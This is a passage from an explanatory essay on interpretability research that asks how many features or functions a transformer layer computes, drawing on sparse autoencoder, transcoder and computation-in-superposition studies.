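Counting features in the neuron activations can also give too many. The activations affect later layers only through what the MLP layer writes to the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. With 3,072 neurons and 768 stream dimensions, at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the output.

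Suppose three neurons write to a two-dimensional residual stream in the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The activations $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ have no active neuron in common, so a dictionary trained on activations could represent them with different features. But both write the vector $(1, 1)$, so no later component can distinguish them using the layer's output.

If few neurons are active, different patterns of activity usually produce different outputs, so three quarters of the features aren't necessarily invisible. In 768 dimensions, any 768 writing directions are normally linearly independent, so two different patterns with at most 384 active neurons each can't write exactly the same vector. They can still write nearly the same vector, and a reader may be unable to tell the small difference from interference.

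A decoder can also recover features better than the model's own components can. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of $k$ active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. With sparse optimisation, the required width grows roughly in proportion to $k$. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs partly because an SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, and they worried that stronger methods might recover features that the model itself can't access.

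### Why larger dictionaries find more features

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. The smallest dictionary had 512 features and the largest had 131,072, or 256 for every neuron.

Where a smaller dictionary had one broad feature, a larger one often had several narrow ones. The researchers called this feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 had three. One responded more strongly to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

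The digit feature reflects a detail of the tokeniser. The tokeniser would have joined two successive digits into one token, so the next token after one made of digits is not a digit. The split corresponds to a real difference in what the model should predict, although few people would have thought to list it.

Many of the narrow features respond to one token in one kind of context. One dictionary had over a hundred features that mainly responded to "the", each in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues mention that such features might be described more simply as a family with two parameters, the token and the context.

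The $n \times m$ count has the same structure. A model that stores 100 tokens and 50 contexts separately has 150 components, but a large enough dictionary can include a feature for each of the 5,000 combinations. The dictionary can therefore grow even when the model has no new components.

The narrow features also have narrower effects. The feature for "the" in mathematical text makes words such as "denominator" more likely, while a more specific one for machine learning does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". Separate effects of the token and the context could also produce this pattern, because their contributions to the logits are summed. To show that the combination has its own function, researchers would have to find an effect beyond that sum.

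Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, choosing the right size would matter less, because a dictionary that is too small would still give a useful coarse description.

Two comparisons suggest that their features are more than artefacts of the method. They trained a second model from a different random start and matched features across the two. The median correlation between a feature's activity and that of its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. When they shuffled the first model's weights, the dictionary contained many features for single tokens, and they could make little sense of the others. Neither comparison establishes how many features the layer has.

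### Whether a right number exists

According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a dictionary with fewer features than the ideal number must leave out or mix concepts, while one with more contains features that never fire or that duplicate others. The ideal number depends on the set of concepts one wants to explain, which Zhang and Wang fix at a stated level of detail. Their framework therefore gives a right number for a chosen level of detail, rather than for the layer itself.

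A joint encoding forces a choice between counting components and counting functions. The two-neuron example has five components (two neurons and three contexts) and six functions. Each list describes the whole network, with no duplicates at its own level. The list of components is better for predicting what a change to one neuron will do in every context, while the list of functions is better for explaining a single prediction the model makes.

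The size of a dictionary can also mislead readers about how much each feature contributes. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs with roughly 4,000 to 128,000 features. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. The features that contributed most were harder to interpret and more often redundant.

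Features in the residual stream are also difficult to count because the layers overlap. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the stream from every layer of a model. The stream changes only gradually between neighbouring layers, so they expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on.

Over many tokens, individual features were active at several layers. For a single token, however, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. The variance in a feature's layer was about a hundred times greater across many tokens than for one token. Correcting for gradual changes in the stream's coordinates gave much the same result.

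Adding up the features found at each layer would therefore count many of them repeatedly. This result doesn't show that the model erases most features after one layer, because the SAE may switch to a different feature, such as a merged one, once a later layer has added something to the stream. The reconstructions also lost information. Substituting them for the stream of the Pythia models raised the loss by 0.40 to 0.57, which is large compared with most of the effects discussed so far.

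### Counting when the neurons are known

Researchers can check these methods on the sparse models with 8,192 neurons per layer, because they know which vectors each layer can write. *Sparse Transformer* reports two studies of the middle layer of its main model, in which at most eight neurons are active at any token.

The researchers first tested whether a dictionary recovers the neurons' writing directions. They trained an SAE on the layer's output and a transcoder on its input and output, giving both the correct number of features (8,192) and limit on active features (eight). For each neuron, they found the learned feature with the most similar direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

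The transcoder also reproduced the output more accurately, with a normalised error of 0.01 against the SAE's 0.038, even though the SAE receives the output it has to reproduce. The transcoder also did better with other limits and training methods, including some that no longer matched the layer's design. The researchers' explanation is that an SAE can rebuild the outputs from convenient directions that differ from those the layer uses. A transcoder also has to reproduce when each output occurs.

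These results favour counting in the input-output map over counting in the output. The count is still imprecise, since even with the right number of features the average cosine is 0.709, well short of a match. The average doesn't show how many neurons each method found, because several neurons can share the same closest feature. The study also doesn't test for joint encodings, since a transcoder that copied a neuron with two uses would get a perfect score for that neuron.

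In the other study, the researchers compressed the same layer by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the sparse layer's output. The normalised error was 0.078. For each sparse neuron, they averaged the activity of the dense neurons over the tokens where the sparse neuron fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total. In the opposite direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the total for each dense neuron.

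Each number is about 2% of the neurons in its layer, so the difference comes from the layers' widths. The 150 may also be too high as a count of uses, because up to seven other sparse neurons are active at the same token and the averages include the activity they cause.

The weights provide more direct evidence of mixing. The reading and writing vectors of a dense neuron had a typical cosine of 0.60 with the corresponding weighted average of the sparse neurons' vectors, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairing. One dense neuron mixed four sparse neurons with unrelated uses:

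- After "own", the sparse neuron promotes parts of the body.
- After "they", it promotes verbs.
- After "together", it promotes "again" and "in".
- After "upon", it promotes expressions of time.

The four uses have different current tokens, and the residual stream holds those tokens, so the information needed for a joint encoding is available. But the dense layer was trained only to match an output vector, which didn't reward using that information. Spreading each sparse neuron over about 20 dense ones is a sign of ordinary superposition. A dense layer trained together with the layers after it might share its neurons differently.

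### How many functions can the weights specify?

The theory of computation in superposition is about how many new functions a layer can compute with a given number of neurons. Detecting every pair among $m$ features takes $m(m-1)/2$ neurons if each pair has its own. The voting construction in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, by Kaarel Hänni, Jake Mendel, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lawrence Chan, can use far fewer.

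Each of its $d$ neurons reads each feature with probability

$$p = \frac{\log^2 m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

and has an offset of −1, so it fires when at least two of the features it reads are present. To detect a particular pair, a reader averages all the neurons that read both of its features. There are about $dp^2 = \log^4 m$ of these.

If both features are present, every neuron in the group fires and the average is at least 1. If only one is present, a neuron in the group fires only if it also reads some other feature that is present. Each such feature affects about a fraction $p$ of the group, so the error stays small as long as few features are present and the layer is wide.

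For a fixed number of present features and an allowed error of $\varepsilon$, a width of about $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ is enough. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the required width is about $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. In both cases, the number of pairs per neuron grows without limit as $m$ increases.

The guarantee is of little use at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that $\log_2^8 m$ is about 25 billion for a million features. There are 500 billion pairs, so the construction would still save neurons if the constants were 1. For a thousand features, the formula gives 97 million neurons for about 500,000 pairs, which is worse than one neuron per pair. A trained network could do much better than the guarantee, so the formula doesn't predict how many functions a real layer computes.

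Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every pair readable in this way. Counting the pairs that a suitable probe can detect would therefore give an enormous number even for a network that had learned nothing. So a function that can be read from a layer's activations is not necessarily one that the model uses.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive an upper limit by counting the information in the weights. Suppose that the same architecture has to be able to compute any chosen list of $F$ pairs, in any order, depending only on its weights. There are $F!$ ways to order the list, so the weights must hold at least $\log_2 F!$ bits, which is roughly $F\log_2 F$. If a network has a fixed number of $n \times n$ weight matrices and each weight holds a fixed number of bits, then $n^2$ must grow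 at least as fast as $F\log F$. Such a network can therefore compute at most on the order of

$$\frac{n^2}{\log n}$$

functions. For $n$ = 1,024, and with constants set to 1, this is about 105,000, or roughly 100 per neuron. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit. By contrast, merely representing features without computing them has a limit that grows exponentially with $n$.

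The construction for all pairs can exceed this limit because it always computes the same set of functions, so the weights don't have to specify which ones. The limit applies to architectures that must be able to compute any list of functions, not to each particular function a network might learn.

Adler and Shavit's argument doesn't depend on how the network encodes its functions, so similar reasoning applies to joint encodings. Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons, a stream of 768 dimensions and 50,000 possible tokens as contexts. The $n \times m$ count allows 154 million functions, but the layer's two matrices contain only 4.7 million weights. At 16 bits per weight, they hold 75 million bits, or less than half a bit per function. The layer therefore can't have an independently chosen function for every pair of a neuron and a token, however well the stream distinguishes the tokens.

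Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good guide to how many features a network computes. This fits the two-neuron example, in which sharing reduced the number of neurons but not the number of connections. A toy model that limits only the number of neurons, such as the one in *Compressed Computation* (2025), can't test a bound set by the number of parameters, because it has plenty of them.

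### A surplus that came from the residual path

A trained network once seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any time. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to the residual connection. The network stores its inputs along 100 random directions in a stream of 1,000 dimensions. The directions overlap slightly, so the residual connection carries a little of each input into the other outputs. The MLP layer has to correct this as well as compute the ReLUs, which makes its real target

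$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ depends on how the directions overlap. Ignoring half the functions gives an average squared error of 0.083 per function when $M$ = 0. The trained network did better than this on sparse inputs only if $M$ was not zero. When the researchers removed $M$ and continued training, the loss quickly returned to the level of a network that computes only half the functions.

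Making the entries of $M$ larger also increased the advantage, up to a point, and a random $M$ worked about as well as the original. Most of what the neurons read and wrote lay along the roughly 50 strongest directions in $M$. A network that the researchers built by hand from $M$ alone reproduced the overall pattern but not the full gain, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

The residual path in this network gave the neurons an error to correct, whereas in a joint encoding it provides the context that tells two uses of a neuron apart. A lower loss alone therefore doesn't show that the neurons compute more functions, which is why an experiment on shared neurons needs a control without the residual path.

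In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and found a real surplus of functions over neurons, but only after changing the loss. With squared error, the network again learned half the functions and ignored the others. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. A network that ignores half the functions had about 28 times as high a fourth-power loss as this one.

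A higher exponent on the error favors spreading it evenly across functions. Suppose a network can either make an error of size $E$ on half the functions and none on the rest, or an error of size $e$ on all of them. With squared error, the even spread is better only if $e$ is below $0.71E$, but with the fourth power it is better as long as $e$ is below $0.84E$.

In the trained network, each function uses five to seven neurons, and each neuron takes part in 10 to 12 functions. To check that the choice of neurons identifies the function, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one function's activations onto the neurons of another. The strongest output switched to the other function in every pair they tested. The outputs rise only about 0.81 times as fast as they should, which limits how much each function leaks into the others.

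This network has no residual stream to help separate functions, so its two functions per neuron come from ordinary superposition. Having more functions than neurons also depends on the training objective, which here is the fourth power of the error, while language models train on cross-entropy. The experiment therefore shows that 50 neurons can learn 100 functions, but not that a language model's neurons would learn to share in the same way.
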